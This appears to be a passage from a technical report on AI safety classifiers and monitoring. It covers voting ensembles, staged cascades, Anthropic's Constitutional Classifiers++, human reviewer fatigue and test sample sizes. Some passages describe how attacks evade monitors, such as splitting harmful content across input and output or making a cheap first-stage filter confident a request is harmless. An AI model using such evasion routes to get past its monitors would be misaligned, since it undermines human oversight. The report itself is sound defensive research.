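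The judges also failed to give a usable verdict 9.7% of the time. Majority vote was very sensitive to these missing verdicts, whereas the veto hardly changed, because it needed four actual votes to reject an item. But a platform that counts every missing verdict as "safe" may let a danger through whenever a detector fails. It should instead record the verdict as missing and run the detector again.

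### HeteroGuard and mixed committees

*HeteroGuard* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested whether different models make a better safety committee than copies of one model. Three small language models voted on whether a chatbot's answer was harmful, and two votes were enough to flag it. The researchers compared all 20 possible committees of three from a pool of six models with three runs of Llama-3.1-8B. They used 5,000 prompts and the answers of five chatbots. A much larger model, Qwen3-235B, supplied the correct labels. The table gives the median for the 20 mixed committees.

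| Chatbot | Mixed: recall | Mixed: false positive rate | Copies: recall | Copies: false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-9B-Chat | 43.6% | 3.5% | 49.6% | 5.4% |
| GLM-4-32B | 41.4% | 4.7% | 51.4% | 6.4% |
| phi-4 | 21.6% | 2.9% | 30.6% | 3.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | 49.5% | 10.8% | 37.9% | 4.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 68.2% | 12.9% | 36.6% | 4.8% |

The paper emphasizes that mixed committees had higher precision on the two GLM chatbots. But the typical mixed committee did not have both higher recall and fewer false alarms than the copies on any chatbot. It flagged less than the copies did on three chatbots and more on the other two. Without a comparison at equal false positive rates, the results don't show whether variety improved detection or only changed how readily the committee flagged.

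One example does show the benefit of combining different models. A chatbot had written a story in which girls taunt and humiliate a boy, and Qwen3-235B labelled it harmful. All three runs of Llama passed it. Llama passed it again in a mixed committee, but a Qwen model and a Gemma model outvoted Llama. The share of answers that were harmful also rose steadily as the number of votes to flag them went from zero to three, so an operator should store the vote count as well as the verdict.

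### Voting in industrial safety systems

Engineers have long combined unreliable detectors in chemical plants, where sensors shut down equipment if the pressure gets too high. In a one-out-of-two system, either of two sensors can trigger the shutdown. In a two-out-of-three system, at least two of three sensors must detect high pressure to trigger it.

A sensor can fail without anyone noticing until the next test. Let λ be the rate of such failures, τ the time between tests, and β the share of failures that disable all the sensors at once, such as a blocked pipe that they share. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, give these approximate probabilities that the system won't respond to a danger:

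one out of two: [(1 − β)λτ]²/3 + βλτ/2

two out of three: [(1 − β)λτ]² + βλτ/2.

The model assumes that a shared failure disables every sensor, so the common-cause term, βλτ/2, is the same in both and no voting rule reduces it.

The two systems differ much more in their false alarms. If each sensor raises false alarms at rate s and takes time d to repair, the formulas in Ye (2020), in *Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae*, give 2s false shutdowns a year for one out of two. For two out of three they give

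6(1 − β)²s²d + βs.

Suppose a sensor fails unnoticed once in 50 years, raises a false alarm once in ten years and takes just under four days to repair. Engineers test it every year, and 5% of failures of either kind affect all the sensors.

| System | Chance of missing a danger | False shutdowns |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 1 in 100 | One in 10 years |
| One out of two | 1 in 1,600 | One in 5 years |
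| Two out of three | 1 in 1,200 | One in 180 years |

Two-out-of-three voting misses slightly more dangers than one-out-of-two voting, but it almost eliminates false shutdowns. Ye points out that false shutdowns are also a safety problem, because operators who stop trusting a system may switch it off, and every restart is an opportunity for human error. Without common-cause failures, the chance of a miss would be 1 in 7,500 for one out of two and 1 in 2,500 for two out of three. Common-cause failures therefore account for most misses in both systems in this example.

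Majority voting works well in a plant because a working pressure sensor nearly always responds to high pressure, so voting only has to make up for the occasional broken sensor. A working safety classifier, however, may still miss a rare danger. If three detectors each catch 30% of a danger, two-out-of-three voting catches only 22%.

Classifiers also seem to share more of their failures than sensors do. Rausand and Lundteigen report that a standard checklist gives sensors a β, the share of one sensor's failures that are common to all of them, of 1–10%. In Kohli's main test, a typical judge was wrong on 32% of the pairs and all nine were wrong together on 5%, so about 16% of a judge's errors were common to the whole panel. In the study by Jain and colleagues, all 14 judges shared at least a third of a typical judge's misses.

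Engineers reduce common-cause failures by looking for what the sensors share, such as a design, a location, software or a maintenance crew. Classifiers can similarly share a base model, training data, a source of labels or a written policy. A probe and a guard model, like the pair in Constitutional Classifiers++, use different inputs, since the probe reads activations and the guard model reads text. But if both were trained on the same labels, they can still repeat the same labelling mistakes.

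### Choosing a rule

An operator with several detectors and a fixed limit on false alarms could proceed as follows.

1. Convert every score to the share of harmless conversations that score at least as high. This takes a lot of data. If a detector may flag only 1 harmless conversation in 20,000, a sample of 100,000 contains about five above the threshold, and a sample of a million about 50.

2. Average the scores of retrained copies of the same model and treat the result as one detector. Repeated answers from one language model are rarely worth their cost.

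3. Collect test cases for each kind of danger and record which detectors respond to each case. If many respond weakly, the average will help. If one responds strongly, it needs the power to raise a flag alone. If none responds, the platform needs a new detector, and no combination rule will substitute for it.

4. Divide the permitted false alarms among the rules. The example platform allows about 10,000 a day, so it could give 5,000 to the average of ten detectors and 500 to each detector's own threshold. The total can't exceed 10,000 on similar traffic, however correlated the detectors are. A specialist in a catastrophic danger should get a larger share, as the cost rule implies.

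5. Compare the ensemble with the best single detector at the same number of flags, separately for each kind of danger. A detector that adds nothing to overall recall may still be worth keeping if it is the only one that catches a severe danger.

6. Match the response to the strength of the evidence. A flag from one detector can send a conversation to a further check, while blocking a user outright may require either agreement between detectors that share little or one detector with a very low false positive rate.

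## Screening in stages and human review

Careful checks usually take too many resources to run on every conversation. A cascade therefore starts with a detector that uses little compute, and the conversations it flags go to a second detector that uses more. People may then review whatever the second detector flags.

### The arithmetic of a cascade

Suppose the first stage of a cascade catches 95% of dangers, and the second stage catches 90% of the dangers that reach it. Together they catch 0.95 × 0.90, or 85.5%, of all dangers. No later stage examines the 5% that the first one misses, so even a perfect second stage could not raise the total above 95%.

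False alarm rates also multiply across stages, which makes a cascade attractive. On the example platform, a first stage that flags 5% of harmless conversations escalates 500,000 of them a day. If the second stage flags 0.2% of those, 1,000 false alarms remain alongside about 85 real dangers. Precision is then about 8%, compared with 0.8% for the single classifier in the running example.

The operator should tune the first stage for recall and the last for precision. A false alarm at the first stage only adds some computation, but a dangerous case missed there is not passed to later stages. A false alarm at the last stage reaches a user or a reviewer.

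The first stage's 95% recall is an average. If it catches all 90 common dangers but only five of the ten rare ones, its recall is still 95%. If the second stage catches 90% of each kind that reaches it, the cascade catches 90% of the common dangers and 45% of the rare ones.

Developers who test each stage separately can't multiply the results to find the cascade's catch rate, because the stages may miss some of the same dangers. If the first stage catches 95% of all dangers and the second catches 90% when tested alone, the cascade could catch anywhere from 85% to 90%. It catches 90% if the second stage would have missed everything the first one dropped. Shared misses therefore do less harm in a cascade than in an ensemble where any detector can raise a flag, but shared false alarms do more harm.

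A cascade can outperform its best stage. In their earlier work on low-compute probes, Cunningham and colleagues often got slightly better results by running a weak classifier before their strongest one than by using the strongest alone. They think the two made different errors, so a lenient first stage removed many of the strong classifier's false alarms but few of its correct flags. They warn that this gain on fixed test data may disappear if attackers can find inputs that reliably get past the weaker model.

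### Which cases to escalate

One way to route cases is to escalate everything that scores above a low threshold. Another is to accept the first detector's high-confidence decisions, whether they flag or clear a case, and escalate only the uncertain cases.

Suppose 40 of the platform's 100 dangerous conversations get a first-stage score above 0.7, 30 score between 0.3 and 0.7, 25 score between 0.01 and 0.3, and five score below 0.01. The top three ranges, from highest to lowest, also contain 5,000, 45,000 and 450,000 harmless conversations. The second stage performs as before. In the last two rows of the table, the platform flags every conversation that scores above 0.7 without a second check.

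| Scores escalated | Second-stage checks | Dangers caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything above 0.01 | 500,000 | 85.5 | 1,000 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 45,000 | 67 | 5,090 |
| 0.01 to 0.7 | 495,000 | 89.5 | 5,990 |

Escalating only conversations that score from 0.3 to 0.7 saves 91% of the second-stage checks but misses the 25 dangers that the first detector scored below 0.3. When dangers are rare, an uncertain score is a poor guide to which conversations need a second check. Even a 5% chance of danger is 500 times the threshold of 0.0001 from the cost rule example. Extending the band down to 0.01 recovers most of those dangers but saves only 1% of the checks, because very few conversations score above 0.7.

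Both rules set a minimum score, and a dangerous conversation that scores below it is never checked again. Cunningham and colleagues point out that an attacker can avoid the strong model by making the weak one confident that a prompt is harmless. A low minimum makes this harder but doesn't prevent it.

The first stage can also screen for subject matter rather than danger. In Constitutional Classifiers++, Cunningham and colleagues describe OpenAI's systems as starting with a fast filter that checks whether a conversation concerns a subject such as biology, then running a more compute-intensive classifier only on the conversations that match. A subject is probably easier to recognize than a disguised danger, but such a filter also escalates every harmless biology question.

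### Constitutional Classifiers++ as a system

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers++ (Cunningham et al., January 2026) replaced the previous generation's two classifiers, one for the user's input and one for the model's output, with a single "exchange classifier" that reads the reply together with the request. Attackers had got past the earlier pair by splitting or disguising harmful material so that neither the input nor the output looked dangerous alone. The exchange classifier withstood attacks better but used 50% more compute.

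They then built a two-stage cascade whose first stage used about a third as much compute as the second. They set the first threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of their known attacks, and the second so that the second stage alone would flag 0.1% of ordinary chats. The first stage passed about 10% of traffic to the second.

A cascade uses an average of C₁ + fC₂ compute per conversation, where C₁ and C₂ are the compute each stage uses on a conversation and f is the share of conversations escalated to the second stage. With C₁ = 1, C₂ = 3 and f = 0.1, the total is 1.3 and the first stage accounts for 77% of it, the same share that Cunningham and colleagues report. Most of the remaining savings therefore had to come from a first stage that used less compute.

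In the final system, a probe that needed almost no extra computation did that screening and escalated about 5.5% of traffic. Removing 77% of the added computation and nearly halving the rest leaves about an eighth, which matches the reported eightfold reduction. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final system adds roughly 1% to the computation needed to run Claude Opus 4, compared with 23.7% for the original classifiers.

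The table compares the four systems. A "high-risk" attack is one that got answers to at least six of eight forbidden questions, with each answer at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's.

| System | Relative computing cost | Live traffic refused | High-risk attacks found | Per 1,000 attack queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation, rebuilt | 100 | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.0187 |
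| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.0089 |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.0088 |
| Final system with probe | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.0051 |

The often-quoted fall in the flag rate from 0.38% to 0.05% is the difference between the original 2025 system and the final one. Anthropic's rebuilt version of the older design refused only 0.073% of traffic, so the new architecture explains only part of the drop. The final system also refused slightly more traffic than the two-stage cascade. On the example platform, a rate of 0.05% would mean 5,000 refusals a day.

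The final system has the lowest rate of successful attacks, but that rate is based on a single success. If its true rate were the same as the two-stage cascade's, a test of 198,000 independent queries would find at most one high-risk attack about 48% of the time. If it were the same as the previous generation's, the chance would be about 12%. The tests also differed, since the systems protected different models and Anthropic changed the rewards and half of the questions partway through.

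None of the paid testers found an attack that worked on all eight questions against either cascade. Expert testers outside the bounty programme did find such attacks on the two-stage version, using automated tools and considerable effort. Cunningham and colleagues also found that software bugs could let attacks through. A cascade adds one more place where a bug can do this, because the second stage never checks a conversation that the software fails to pass on.

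### Why adding a probe helped

The final system doesn't discard the probe's score after escalation. It combines that score with the second classifier's:

final logit = 0.55 × probe logit + 0.45 × classifier logit.

If the probe gives +4 and the classifier −2, the combined score is +1.3. With a threshold of zero, the system flags the conversation, although the classifier alone would have passed it.

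Combining the probe with a separately trained classifier stopped substantially more attacks than either did alone. Pairing that classifier with a smaller one of the same type gave only a modest gain. On attack data, the first classifier's ranking of conversations also agreed more with the smaller classifier's than with the probe's. All three learned from the same kind of data, so the probe probably differs because it reads activations instead of text.

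Cunningham and colleagues chose the weights for this comparison on the test data, which usually makes a combination look better than it is. The effect was probably small here, because equal weights did almost as well. The probe's training labels are a more lasting concern. They came from another Anthropic classifier, so the probe may miss the same things that classifier misses. The probe alone also flagged more harmless scientific requests than the external classifiers did, which is a good reason to use it to escalate requests and not to refuse them.

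### Reviewer capacity

Some decisions, such as banning a user or alerting the authorities, need human review. At 10 million conversations a day, a false positive rate of 1% sends 100,000 harmless conversations to reviewers. If each reviewer spends two minutes on a conversation and reads for six hours a day, the platform needs about 560 reviewers. If it has 60, they can handle 10,800 flags a day, so the platform has to raise the threshold until the false positive rate is about 0.1%. The two-stage cascade in the first example produces about 1,085 flags a day, which would take about six reviewers.

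The number of reviewers therefore fixes the threshold, whatever value the cost rule gives. If traffic doubles and staffing stays the same, the permitted false positive rate halves, and the platform will miss some dangers it used to catch. An operator can avoid raising the threshold by asking reviewers to work faster, but then the reviewers miss dangers instead, and those misses are harder to notice. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a report on AI agents, describes how repeated approval requests wear reviewers down until they approve by reflex. It also warns that people come to trust automated output and stop forming their own view.

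Reviewers may not notice that their checking has become superficial. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an AI agent whose work sometimes contained hidden defects. Participants often missed the defects while feeling highly confident, because they ran generic checks or misread evidence of a defect.

### The low-prevalence effect

Even a careful reviewer with plenty of time may miss a larger share of dangers when they are rare. In visual search experiments, people look for a target, such as a weapon in an X-ray of a bag, and say whether it is there. In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found that people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect.

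Experienced professionals also miss more targets when targets are rare. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of 14 radiologists over nine months. About 1% of the images the radiologists read in that period showed cancer. Six of the radiologists later read all 100 inserted images in a laboratory session, where half showed cancer.

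| Setting | Cancers missed | Normal images flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic, about 1% with cancer | 30% | 20% |
| Laboratory, 50% with cancer | 12% | 27% |

All six laboratory readers found seven of the 15 cancers that the clinic had missed, so those seven were clearly visible. Evans and colleagues acknowledge that the clinic and the laboratory differed in more than prevalence, but they argue that motivation can't explain the result, since the radiologists believed that the clinic images belonged to real patients.

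A reviewer is in effect one more stage in the cascade. If reviewers missed 30% of the 85.5 dangers that reach them, the platform would catch about 60 of its 100 dangers, compared with about 75 if they missed 12%.

The remedy depends on whether rarity changes people's threshold or their ability to tell the cases apart. Psychologists measure both. With h for the share of targets found, f for the false positive rate, and z for the function that converts a proportion to a position on the bell curve,

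sensitivity: d′ = z(h) − z(f)

criterion: c = −½[z(h) + z(f)].

A higher criterion means a person needs more evidence before saying yes. In the mammogram study, these formulas give a criterion of −0.28 in the laboratory and 0.16 in the clinic. Sensitivity was 1.8 in the laboratory and 1.4 in the clinic, but with only 50 cases of each kind, that difference could be due to chance.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's criterion (how much evidence they needed before reporting a target) rose by about 1.8 standard deviations, while their sensitivity (how well they could tell targets from non-targets) showed no reliable change. The size of the shift is uncertain because small studies reported larger shifts than big ones, which suggests that studies with weak results went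 unpublished, and because more than half of the eligible comparisons lacked usable data. In most of the experiments, targets appeared in 2–5% of images, far more often than one in 100,000.

Mitroff and Biggs (2014), in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, studied much rarer targets using data from a game in which players search luggage for illegal items. They found that detection rose with the logarithm of an item's frequency. Players spotted 92% of targets that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Detection depended on how often each particular item appeared, so a review queue full of common dangers may do little to keep reviewers alert to a rare one.

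In *Highly dangerous road hazards are not immune from the low prevalence effect*, people watching driving videos were less likely to report even a very dangerous hazard when hazards were rare.

### Evidence from labelling and moderation

The evidence closest to content moderation comes from people who label images to train AI. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), annotators missed more targets as targets became rarer. Combining several annotators' judgments usually reduced errors, but it did not reduce misses when only 10% of images contained a target. In one experiment, individuals in that condition missed more than half of the targets, so a majority vote missed even more.

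There is little evidence on professional moderators. In *Accuracy prompts protect professional content moderators from the illusory truth effect*, moderators judged headlines more accurate if they had seen them before, which shows that they have ordinary cognitive biases. The study did not test whether they overlook rare violations.

Moderators could also drift the other way. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which people sorted items into categories without learning whether they were right. As one category became rarer, people stretched it to include milder cases. Immediate feedback reversed this, probably because it kept showing them that most items were harmless. When moderators read messages one at a time and seldom learn the outcome, their work may resemble these sorting tasks more than a search for a hidden weapon. A platform would have to measure which way its own reviewers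 drift.

### Attempts at a remedy

Most simple fixes for the effect have failed. In 2007 Wolfe and colleagues tried seven changes, including slower responses and searching in pairs. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, the only change that improved detection of rare targets was inserting short bursts in which targets were common and people learned whether they were right. The bursts also raised false alarms, as one would expect if they mainly lowered people's criterion for reporting a target.

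Newly trained airport screeners also did better during such a burst of frequent threats, and the improvement lasted when threats became rare again, as Hopkin reports in *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*. But other experiments suggest the benefit wears off within a few dozen images.

Fleck and Mitroff (2007) found that people who missed a target often knew it was there but had answered too quickly, and they corrected themselves when they had the chance. An "undo" button is easy to add, but later experiments found that it didn't help with harder searches. Lapses of attention may matter more. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) attributes most misses to them.

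In one experiment, people picked the item that looked most like a target instead of saying whether a target was present, and the low-prevalence effect disappeared (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026, *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*). The effect returned in a follow-up study that asked people to pick an item and then decide whether it was a target. So people could still find the best candidate but had become reluctant to call it a target.

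This suggests asking reviewers for a suspicion score and letting the operator choose the threshold. The scores would probably drift too. Evans and colleagues cite a study in which radiologists' confidence ratings shifted with prevalence while AUROC did not change. An operator could correct for this drift by moving the threshold, as long as reviewers still ranked cases equally well.

### One reader or two

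When two reviewers read each case, the operator needs a rule for disagreements. Suppose each reviewer misses 30% of dangers and flags 20% of harmless cases, as in the mammography clinic, and their errors are independent. Acting on either reviewer's flag cuts misses to 9% but raises false positives to 36%. Requiring both to agree cuts false positives to 4% but raises misses to 51%. As with labelling, one flag should be enough to keep a possible severe danger under review. The Australian service Breast Screen Victoria sends disagreements to a third reader. At the rates assumed here, that reader would see 32% of harmless cases.

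Real errors are only partly independent. Wolfe, Hulleman and colleagues (2024), in *In simple but challenging search tasks, most errors are stochastic*, showed people the same images twice without telling them. At a miss rate of 30%, a second look would leave 9% of targets undetected if errors were independent and 30% if they were fully repeated. The study's results fell 20–30% of the way from the first case to the second, which would leave 13–15% undetected. But the participants looked for letters that were plain once found, and in related work people tended to miss faint targets both times. For dangers that are hard to recognize, a specialist is therefore a better second reader than another generalist.

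The extra reading time might also go to planted test cases. Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, compared two readers per image with one reader who also saw many planted targets, at equal workload. In the more realistic of two experiments, the single reader with planted targets found more real targets but raised more false alarms, and was about as good at telling targets from non-targets. Chen and Howe concluded that the method did not merit a clinical trial. Each experiment had only seven pairs of untrained readers.

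### Ordering the queue and planting test cases

When there are more flags than reviewers can read, those at the end of the queue go unread. Sorting by probability alone favours common dangers, so the operator should also weight each flag by severity, as in the cost rule. A flag with a 1% chance of involving a biological weapon can then come ahead of one with a 20% chance of involving minor fraud.

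A severe danger may also warrant its own review queue. Two weapons cases among the cascade's 1,085 daily flags make up 0.2% of what reviewers read. If specialists read only the 50 flags that concern biology, the same two cases make up 4%. The luggage game results suggest the specialists would miss fewer of them, though nobody appears to have tested this on moderators.

Planted cases can raise that share further. Adding ten known weapons cases to the specialists' queue would bring it to 20%, but would give them a fifth more to read. Many countries already require something similar at airports, where software adds fake weapons to X-ray images of real bags and tells the screener immediately afterwards that they were fake. Screeners whose scores fall too low have to retrain.

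Becker and colleagues tested the idea on 102 students who searched for a letter that appeared in 10% of images. Scattering 50 planted targets among 250 ordinary images improved detection of the real ones, and false alarms stayed below 2.2%. But when the students had to look for two letters, the benefit for each depended on how often the researchers had planted that letter. Eye tracking showed that the students looked more readily at shapes that resembled the planted targets, but did not search more thoroughly.

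Planted cases therefore have to resemble the dangers that matter most. If a platform plants mostly ordinary fraud, it may train its reviewers to find fraud without improving their detection of weapons requests. It can't plant cases of a danger that nobody there has thought of. The platform also needs to keep planted cases out of real enforcement, as Evans and colleagues did by giving theirs fictitious names and blocking any official report.

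## Testing detection of rare dangers before release

Before release, a developer can test the classifier on known cases of every danger it should catch. Once the platform is running, planted cases show whether reviewers still notice a danger.

### The order of a test

A developer who has already seen the results can choose categories or thresholds that flatter the classifier, so the order of the steps matters.

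1. List the kinds of danger by severity, and set a recall target for each kind. A broad heading such as "weapons" should be split if recognizing its parts takes different knowledge.

2. Collect cases of each kind from sources that played no part in training, with different lengths, positions and disguises. Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails*, describe one way to do this. They had language models draft dangerous medical questions, and people with medical backgrounds discarded the implausible ones and rewrote the rest. Some of the 1,100 finished questions are direct and some use fiction or role-play. About 40% pose as professional or forensic queries.

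3. Fix the false positive rate on realistic traffic. The developer sets the threshold on a large sample of ordinary conversations from the product and leaves it there. The sample needs little labelling, because at a base rate of 1 in 100,000, only about four conversations in 400,000 are dangerous. For a probe, the threshold needs rechecking whenever the language model changes. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) counts a probe as damaged if an update at least doubles or halves its false positive rate at the old threshold.

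4. Run the classifier on the dangerous cases and report recall for each kind, with the number of cases and an interval. If the developer then adjusts the classifier to fix its misses, the next test needs new cases.

### How each measure can mislead

Suppose 90 of the example platform's 100 daily dangers are common and ten are rare and severe. The table compares three imaginary classifiers:

- The narrow classifier scores the 90 common dangers above every harmless conversation, but scores the severe ones like typical harmless conversations.
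- The broad classifier scores all 100 dangers just below the 5,000 highest-scoring harmless conversations.
- The blunt classifier scores all 100 just below the 50,000 highest-scoring harmless conversations.

Accuracy and the three recall figures assume a threshold that flags 0.1% of harmless conversations, or 10,000 a day.

| Measure | Narrow | Broad | Blunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 99.90% | 99.90% | 99.90% |
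| F1 at the best threshold | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.004 |
| AUROC | 0.95 | 0.9995 | 0.995 |
| Area under the precision-recall curve | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| Partial AUROC, false positive rates up to 1% | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| Recall | 90% | 100% | 0% |
| Worst-category recall | 0.1% | 100% | 0% |
| Severity-weighted recall | 8% | 100% | 0% |

All three classifiers have the same accuracy, but the broad one is the best choice because it catches every danger within the limit on false alarms. The blunt classifier has a higher AUROC than the narrow one, although it catches nothing at this threshold. Real classifiers can have a milder form of the same problem. For example, McKenzie and colleagues' best probe had 43% recall despite a high AUROC.

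F1 strongly favours the narrow classifier. With TP for dangers caught, FP for false alarms and FN for misses,

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN),

so one false alarm counts as much as one miss. On a platform where danger is rare, that rewards a classifier for staying silent. On a test set with equal numbers of dangerous and harmless cases, F1 can hide a high false positive rate instead. A classifier with 80% recall and a 5% false positive rate has an F1 of 0.86 on such a set, and so does one with 95% recall and a 25% false positive rate.

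Guard model developers still rely on F1. *TRACE* (2026), a safety benchmark, calls it "a reliable indicator of safety judgment correctness", though it also reports both error rates. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on a chip for running language models, shows that guard models with similar F1 scores can differ widely in how much harmless content they flag. The chip's developers tested guard models on 72,229 items from 21 public benchmarks. Their own Polyglot-DC2-Guard came within one F1 point of Qwen3Guard-Gen-4B on all four averages, but flagged 9.8% of harmless content, less than half of Qwen3Guard's rate.

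The area under the precision-recall curve is the average of the precision measured at each dangerous case, with the threshold just low enough to flag that case. The broad classifier raises 5,000 false alarms before it flags its first dangerous case, so its precision never exceeds 2%. The narrow classifier scores higher because it has perfect precision on the 90 common dangers, even though it fails on the other ten. The measure also depends heavily on the proportion of dangerous cases in the test set. If the test set had only 100 harmless conversations, the broad classifier would usually score a perfect 1.

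Partial AUROC is the average recall over a limited range of false positive rates. *LeakBoost* (2026), a paper on privacy attacks, argues that partial AUROC is more stable than recall at a single rate, and reports both. But nine tenths of the range from 0% to 1% lies above 0.1%, so the average mostly reflects recall at those higher rates. A classifier that catches no dangers at false positive rates below 0.1% and 90% of them above it scores 0.81, while one that catches 60% throughout scores 0.60. An operator who can tolerate a false positive rate of only 0.05% needs the second classifier, despite its lower score.

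Recall at a fixed false positive rate shows how the classifier will perform for the operator, provided the harmless test cases resemble the platform's traffic. The narrow classifier still scores 90% on this measure. Worst-category recall reveals that classifier's failure on severe dangers, but it is sensitive to chance. If a classifier catches 90% of each of ten kinds of danger, and the test has 20 cases of each, then about three times in four at least one kind will have a measured recall of 80% or less.

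Severity-weighted recall weights each case by the harm that missing it would do. The table gives each severe danger 100 times the weight of a common one, so the ten severe cases carry 92% of the total weight, and missing one lowers the score by about nine percentage points. The weights are also a matter of judgment, and a developer can choose weights that favor the classifier unless they are fixed beforehand.

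A useful report gives recall separately for each kind of danger, at the false positive rate the operator will use, and adds a weighted total only when ranking several classifiers.

### The argument from privacy attacks

Privacy researchers have had a similar debate about membership inference attacks, which try to tell whether a particular example was in a model's training data. In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) object to judging these attacks by average accuracy. They compare a hypothetical attack that identifies a known 0.1% of users perfectly and guesses at random on the rest with one that is right 50.05% of the time on every user. Both have the same average accuracy, but only the first seriously threatens anyone's privacy, because it is certain about a few users.

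They then tested a real attack that guesses "member" when the model's error on an example is low. Its accuracy was 60% on a balanced set of members and non-members. Among the 1% of examples it was most confident were members, it was right only 48% of the time, while it was always right about the 1% it was most confident were non-members. The attack was good at identifying non-members, which counts as much toward accuracy as identifying members. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, its recall was zero.

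AUROC has the same weakness, because more than half of that attack's score came from false positive rates above 50%, which no attacker would accept. Carlini and colleagues recommend reporting recall at a very low false positive rate, such as 0.1% or 0.001%, and plotting the whole curve on a logarithmic scale to make the low rates visible. They designed an attack to have high recall at these rates, and it found ten times as many members at low false positive rates as earlier attacks.

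The argument applies only partly to safety classifiers, because they need high recall as well as a low false positive rate. Like an attacker, a platform needs very few false alarms, so a classifier's performance at high false positive rates is irrelevant to it. But an attacker succeeds by exposing a few people with certainty, while a monitor that catches 0.1% of dangers with certainty and misses the rest has failed.

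The shape of the ROC curve matters even when average performance is similar. Ray plotted the curves of three judges with AUROCs of about 0.81 and found visible differences at low false positive rates.

### How many cases a test needs

If a classifier's true recall is 95%, the chance that it catches all of n independent cases is 0.95ⁿ. For 59 cases, that is 4.8%. A developer who sees no miss in 59 cases can therefore say with 95% confidence that recall is above 95%. In general, the number of cases needed to show that an error rate is below e, with no errors in the test, is

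n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − e),

which is roughly 3/e. The table also shows the number needed if the test allows one error.

| Claim, with 95% confidence | Cases, no errors | Cases, one error |
|---|---|---|
| Recall above 90% | 29 | 46 |
| Recall above 95% | 59 | 93 |
| Recall above 99% | 299 | 473 |
| False positive rate below 0.1% | about 3,000 | about 4,740 |
| False positive rate below 0.01% | about 30,000 | about 47,400 |

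These are minimum sizes, and a good classifier can easily fail such a test. One with a true recall of 99% catches all 59 cases only 55% of the time, and one with 97% recall does so only 17% of the time. If the developer keeps adding cases until the classifier passes, the 95% confidence no longer holds.

Testing for many kinds of danger also takes more cases of each. If a developer makes ten separate claims at 95% confidence, the chance that at least one is wrong can be as high as 40%. To keep that chance below 5% across all ten, the developer needs 104 cases of each kind with no misses, or 1,040 in total.

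The cases must also be independent. Suppose a developer writes 59 requests by rewording six originals, and the classifier treats all versions of an original alike. The test then has only six independent cases, and catching all six shows only that recall is above 61%.

Harmless cases are much easier to find. To measure a false positive rate of 0.1% to within a tenth of its value, a developer needs about 384 false alarms, which takes about 384,000 harmless conversations. The example platform handles that many in an hour. But it may take years to see 59 real cases of a rare danger, so experts have to write most of the dangerous test cases. Recall on these written cases is evidence of recall on real ones only to the extent that the experts correctly guessed what real requests would look like.

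When the classifier does miss some cases, the developer can report a Wilson interval. With n cases, a measured recall of r and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its ends are

[r + z²/2n ± z√(r(1 − r)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n).

### A test that changed its answer

In *Regime-Conditional Verification*, Sandoval and Topcu (2026) illustrate how much sample size matters. They built a wrapper that corrects an existing safety classifier without retraining it. Probes on the classifier estimate the chance that its verdict conflicts with the operator's written policy. If a verdict is more likely wrong than right, the wrapper reverses it.

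The wrapper uses separate probes for "safe" and "unsafe" verdicts because a wrong "safe" verdict is a missed danger, while a wrong "unsafe" verdict is a false alarm. When the researchers used one shared probe for both kinds of error instead, agreement with the policy was lower in all 60 comparisons. On one dataset, the shared probe caught 24% of the unsafe items that the classifier WildGuard had missed, while the separate probes caught 38%.

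Across three classifiers and two datasets, the wrapper caught 29–81% of the unsafe items that the classifiers had missed. The 81% was for a classifier called Beaver. Its accuracy rose from 78.7% to 92.0%, but its false positive rate also rose, from 1.8% to 8.8%. A language model applying the policy supplied the labels treated as correct, so the wrapper may also have learned that model's mistakes.

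The researchers also simulated changes in traffic and required a classifier to pass a test after each change. In one case, recall had to be at least 76.05% and the false positive rate at most 6.92%. The table shows how Llama Guard 3, without the wrapper, performed on two test sets with the same mix of traffic.

| Unsafe items | Recall | 95% interval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 573 | 76.4% | 72.8–79.7% | Pass |
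| 47 | 72.3% | 58.2–83.1% | Fail |

Both tests used the same classifier. It failed the test with 47 unsafe items, where each item changes measured recall by 2.1 percentage points, but would have passed if it had caught two more. It passed the test with 573 items, and catching three fewer would have made it fail. Both intervals contain the required 76.05%, so neither test shows whether the classifier's true recall meets the requirement. Measuring its recall to within one percentage point would take about 6,900 unsafe items.

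The wrapper can also detect changes in traffic without new labels. When the researchers gradually added one kind of harmful content at a time, the system raised an alarm in all 100 runs, at a point when the added kind made up a median of 11.5% of traffic. It also raised false alarms in 14 of 90 runs with no change. Such a system can detect a large influx of new content, but a danger that appears once in 100,000 conversations would not set it off.

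### Recall by kind of danger

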